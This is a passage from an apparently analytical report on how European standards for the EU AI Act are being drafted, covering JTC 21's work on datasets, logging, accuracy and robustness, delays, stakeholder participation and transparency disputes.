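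As part of a wider reform, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would delete Article 10(5) and move its permission to a new Article 4a, which would also extend the permission to other AI systems. The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Parliament and the Council can change a proposal before they adopt it, so the final wording may differ from the Commission's. If the permission did move, it would fall outside Articles 9 to 15, whose essential requirements the requested standards have to cover, and WG 3 would have less reason to return to it.

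#### Where the drafts stand

WG 3 reviewed both drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. In February, ETUC reported that the group was still adjusting them and aimed to submit them to the Commission by 15 June, before public enquiry. In July, Portail Qualité still listed both as under development.

DIN's entry for prEN 18283 gives November 2026 as the date of the draft, but it already showed that date in May. The date is probably a planned one, so it does not prove that the public enquiry has opened. In August, DIN listed no draft for prEN 18284. On 28 October, a newsletter item on the CEN-CENELEC website described the AI Act standards as a whole as in the "final stretch" before publication, but this is weak evidence of the status of these two.

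#### What the drafts take from SC 42

The clearest borrowing in Davenport's outline is in clause 9 of the dataset draft, which takes its terms for releasing datasets from ISO/IEC 12792, SC 42's transparency taxonomy. The drafters also have a JTC 21 technical report whose quality measures come partly from ISO/IEC 5259-2, according to iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*. Some of those measures may be included in prEN 18284, which covers the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of datasets, but the outline does not mention the 5259 series.

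JTC 21 has decided subject by subject whether to adopt ISO/IEC texts or write its own. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (September 2024) reported that the committee had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context". Around the same time, WG 3 voted to adopt the ISO/IEC 5259 series directly.

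The standards on logging, or automatically recording what a system does, combine the two approaches. ISO/IEC 24970, which WG 3 handles as a parallel project under SC 42's lead, describes logging capabilities and an information model. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, makes that text a normative reference and adds requirements based on the AI Act. Its definition of harm, taken from JTC 21's own draft on risk management, includes "interference with fundamental rights". The same arrangement could work for data, with SC 42 providing the measures and Europe setting rules for their use.

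### Where accuracy and robustness went

The main European requirements for accuracy and robustness are in prEN 18229, the trustworthiness framework. JTC 21's Working Group 4 (WG 4), which deals with foundational and societal aspects, is drafting it, rather than WG 3. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, a call from an EU-funded programme for standards experts, invited specialists to join either group.

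In February 2026 the framework had two parts, and part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. WG 4 had finished its version of part 2 and was about to send it to the Commission. JTC 21 then divided the framework into five:

| Subject | Part in February 2026 | Part after the division | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 1 | 1 | Submitted to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 | Draft dated January 2027 in DIN's catalogue |
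| Human oversight | 1 | 3 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 4 | German project opened in August 2026 |
| Robustness | 2 | 5 | German project opened in August 2026 |

DIN still had part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness" after its description had changed to transparency, so the change is easy to miss. DIN lists accuracy as part 4 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* and robustness as part 5, both under WG 4 and with a starting date of 4 August 2026. The drafters already had the text from February, so they are unlikely to be starting from nothing. But the new parts are behind the one on logging, which CEN plans to publish in May 2027. Unless the Commission extends or replaces its request, it will expire on 28 February 2027, before even that part is out.

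The request defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task for which its developers designed it, which is broader than the share of correct answers. Providers must choose suitable measures, declare the results and show that the measures work, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the hiring example, overall recall (0.86) would be a poor measure by itself, even if the company calculated it carefully.

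Robustness raises a similar problem. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a standard has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system should withstand. A hiring tool, for example, may have to give the same answer when an applicant uses an unusual CV layout. The Commission's request requires at least a range of technical options that providers can choose from according to the system's purpose. As of November 2025, *Lost in Vagueness* found that the planned standards were still too general to offer this. The formal proofs in part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 could be one option, but part 5 of the European framework would still have to tell providers how to choose the disturbances a proof should cover.

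## Where the two views part, and what the evidence shows

The two views overlap more than they seem to, since both leave room for adopted ISO/IEC texts and new European ones. They disagree about which parts of a standard have to be European, what it costs to write them, and who should have a say.

### Whether protecting rights changes the technical content

Two pairs of WG 3 projects allow a rough comparison. In each pair, one document describes the tasks an AI system might perform and the other describes how to measure its performance. ISO/IEC leads the drafting of the pair for language systems, ISO/IEC 23281 and 23282. JTC 21 is itself writing the pair for computer vision (systems that interpret images and video), prEN 18288 and prEN 18281.

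The risk to people's rights does not explain why language and vision are treated differently. A program that reads CVs and one that recognises faces can both discriminate, so if protecting people required European methods of measurement, language would need them as much as vision. CEN and CENELEC prepared the March 2026 draft of prEN 18281 under the Commission's request, but neither its foreword nor its overview gives a reason for the European route. SC 42 may have had a suitable project on language and none on vision, though that is a guess.

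Most of the vision draft is about measurement. To score a system that sorts whole images into categories, a tester can use precision and recall as they stand, and the draft refers to existing standards. Object detection takes an extra step. The system draws a box around each pedestrian it finds, and this box rarely coincides with the one a human annotator drew, so the tester has to decide how close is close enough. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU):

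IoU = area the two boxes share / total area they cover

Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels square and the system's box is 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A tester who accepts anything above 0.5 would count the pedestrian as found, but one who sets the limit at 0.75 would count a missed pedestrian and a false detection, which lowers both recall and precision. Two companies could therefore publish different scores for identical results, and the draft tries to prevent this by specifying what testers must report about each calculation.

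None of this arithmetic depends on European law. The draft has 39 entries for evaluation methods, and no heading in its table of contents concerns differences between groups of people. It refers readers to prEN 18284 for more on datasets. But its scope states that the choice and interpretation of metrics should reflect where the system will be used and what its errors could lead to. Rights become relevant here, because someone has to decide whether 0.5 is good enough for a car. On this evidence, Europe can use the same measurement methods as the rest of the world and still need its own rules for applying them.

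The vision draft already depends on SC 42, because its only normative reference is to ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, the specification on classification performance that Europe does not seem to have adopted. The reference specifies the year, so only the 2022 edition applies. But the draft's overview describes ISO/IEC 4213 as also covering regression, clustering and recommendation, which are covered by the successor that SC 42 is still drafting. The draft also cites prEN 18229-2 for robustness, a subject that JTC 21 has since moved to part 5. The drafters can easily correct both points, but a provider that wants legal certainty needs to know which text applies.

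European authorship doesn't guarantee suitable content, either. In February 2025, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards against the criteria that HAS consultants use, according to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under these criteria, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The officials found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The JRC had criticised the international texts for some of the same reasons.

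The Commission also plans to do the final assessment of the AI Act standards with its own staff and the JRC, although it can still call on outside consultants.

### Building a European standard on an international one

The logging standards are the best test of a compromise between the two views. In *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 as a deliberate division of labour in which SC 42 supplies the technical specification, and JTC 21 places it within the regulatory framework and adds Annex Z.

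A company that sells a hiring tool, for example, has to record the tool's operation under Article 12 of the AI Act. The European draft sets the requirements and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for how to record events. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, allows this. Under a passage that adamleonsmith quotes, a company can meet a harmonised standard's requirements by following another standard that the harmonised one cites normatively. Following ISO/IEC 24970 alone would not be enough, because the legal link to Article 12 is in the European text.

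This arrangement keeps the legal decisions in Europe and means JTC 21 doesn't have to invent another log format. It also makes JTC 21 dependent on SC 42's revisions. A dated reference may leave the European standard citing an old edition, but with an undated one the latest edition applies automatically, so SC 42 could change part of what European providers have to do. Neither logging standard was final in June 2026, when Smith described them, so the arrangement had yet to pass the Commission's review.

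Adapting an ISO/IEC standard is also unlikely to work when the standard and the Act start from different ideas. The Commission assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective, and ruled the standard unsuitable. JTC 21 can add a European requirement to a list of logged events, but changing the concept of risk in a management standard would be much harder, because a company uses that concept throughout, from planning to monitoring. The 21 national bodies that approved the unchanged adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 were therefore supporting an ordinary European standard, without harmonised status.

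Writing a replacement was difficult too. The European draft, prEN 18286, failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments. After JTC 21 revised it, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard supporting the Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October, and announced the citation on 19 October. Citation came three months after adoption, which is quick for a process that can take years.

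EN 18286 is the strongest evidence that a standard written in Europe can do what the Commission wants. It is weaker evidence about WG 3's drafts, because JTC 21's Working Group 2 wrote it and it covers how a company organises itself. The standards on datasets and bias must set testable requirements for the data themselves, and the Commission has not yet accepted a standard of that kind under the Act.

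### The cost in time

JTC 21 missed its first deadline, April 2025, and then a second one. The second was August 2025 according to European Parliament Research, but August 2026 according to the JTC 21 presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). JTC 21 missed it either way, since only EN 18286 was ready by August 2026.

In that presentation, JTC 21 attributed the delay to the technical complexity of the standards, the need for consensus and the arrival of many experts new to drafting. It had already shortened administrative steps and assigned more resources to the work. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* adds that experts were arguing about working methods, governance and the rules on participation. Such disagreements were likely with hundreds of people from 35 countries involved.

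In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work. According to their update, a standard could go straight to publication after a positive public enquiry, without a formal vote. Small groups of experts would also finish the six most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups. These measures save time by removing opportunities to object, since the formal vote gives members a second look at a text and a small group hears fewer opinions. The first measure also helps only if the enquiry succeeds, and prEN 18286 failed its enquiry.

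The EU then changed the law. In late 2025, as ETUC reported, the Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems should apply only once standards and other support were available. The amendment that Parliament and the Council adopted, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), led to fixed dates instead. European Parliament Research name the late standards as one of the reasons for the postponement. The resulting timetable is tight in places:

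| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | First deadline for the standards |
| August 2025 or August 2026 | Second deadline (sources differ) |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the main high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |
| 28 February 2027 | The Commission's request expires |
| 3 March 2027 | Planned publication of prEN 18281, on computer vision |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment |
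| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |

The vision standard is due three days after the request expires. JTC 21 submitted it to public enquiry in March 2026, already five months behind the schedule in the catalogue.

The postponement for recruitment tools is 16 months, which gives companies more time to prepare but makes job applicants wait longer for the Act's protection. People who want stronger European standards have to take this delay seriously, because a strict standard doesn't protect anyone while it is still a draft.

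It is less clear that adoption would have avoided the delay. Europe quickly adopted the finished ISO/IEC 5259 series, but those texts do not fully cover Article 10 of the Act. JTC 21 could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which has existed since 2023, long before EN 18286 was ready, but the Commission would still have needed something else for Article 17. The fairer comparison is with standards that combine European and international texts, such as the one on logging, which is due in May 2027, ten months after EN 18286 came out. One example of each method cannot settle which is faster, but these two do not suggest that borrowing from SC 42 always saves time.

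### Who takes part and who decides

In JTC 21, several organisations represent people who might otherwise have little influence. EU law recognises four of them for this purpose and provides for their funding. The amounts in the Commission's reply are annual averages for their work on standards in every field:

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2, which wrote EN 18286 |
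| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mainly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Other groups, such as 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, also take part. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 organisations that can comment on drafts as partners or liaisons. Only the national standards bodies can vote. But SBS's position shows that a small firms' organisation can lead important work, and ANEC's experts can follow WG 3's drafts on data and bias as they develop.

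The same four organisations have more difficulty at the international level, where the Commission says they still struggle to contribute to standards. It also says that long projects and the cost of taking part are among their main problems in standardisation generally. When Europe adopts an SC 42 text unchanged, consumer groups and unions can comment at the public enquiry, but by then JTC 21 can no longer correct the text. Parallel development lets them comment earlier, if they have someone with time to read the drafts.

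CEN and CENELEC have members from 34 countries, seven of which are outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. The United States, China and Japan are not among them, so their standards bodies have more influence over a text from SC 42 than over one that JTC 21 writes. For a company that sells worldwide, that wider influence is a reason to prefer SC 42's texts, but it is a weaker reason when the standard has to apply the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

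#### The dispute over transparency

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

The Commission disputed the claim of industry dominance, citing a March 2025 JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also argued that industry's involvement was reasonable because the work is highly technical and companies are the main users of the standards. The questionnaire is hard to check because its results are on an internal platform, and the membership list there names only the national body that appointed each expert. The "independents"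 could also include consultants who work for industry. Neither the complaint's claim about large companies nor the Commission's answer can be tested properly until the experts' affiliations are public.

The legal argument was about when a standard becomes part of EU law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Public.Resource.Org* case that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards at issue because they formed part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as applying only after a standard is cited in the Official Journal. On that reading, EN 18286 became part of EU law in October 2026, while the 1,288 comments that helped shape it remain private working papers. In a letter of 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public might also have a right to the agendas, minutes and lists of participants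 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The headline of her office's news release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised what remained to be done.

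The decision supports the Commission's oversight of JTC 21 and gives some support to critics of the committee's secrecy. It does not show that SC 42 would be more open. The inquiry concerned the Commission, which can ask CEN and CENELEC to change their procedures but has no comparable authority over ISO and IEC.

#### The October 2026 proposal

In October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported that the proposal aimed to speed up the system and give smaller companies more representation. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), an article for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, says it also covers transparency, inclusiveness and common specifications.

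Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, when suitable standards are missing. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to use that power, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not satisfy the Act. It could also issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards.

Common specifications appeal to supporters of European drafting because the Commission is publicly accountable and would not have to wait for hundreds of experts to agree. But the Commission would still need people who know how to measure bias in a dataset, and JTC 21 has had trouble finding enough of them. Supporters of international standards have more reason to worry, because a Commission specification could differ more from SC 42's work than a text from JTC 21, whose experts often serve on both committees.

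Adach also mentions that public access to harmonised standards affects the use of international standards in EU regulation, a problem any new law will have to face. ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their texts. If the public has a right to read the standards that form part of EU law, it is unclear whether that right extends to the ISO/IEC documents those standards cite normatively. JTC 21 will face this question with the logging standard, and with the computer vision standard if the reference to TS 4213 is kept. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the new regulation, so it may come too late to help with either.
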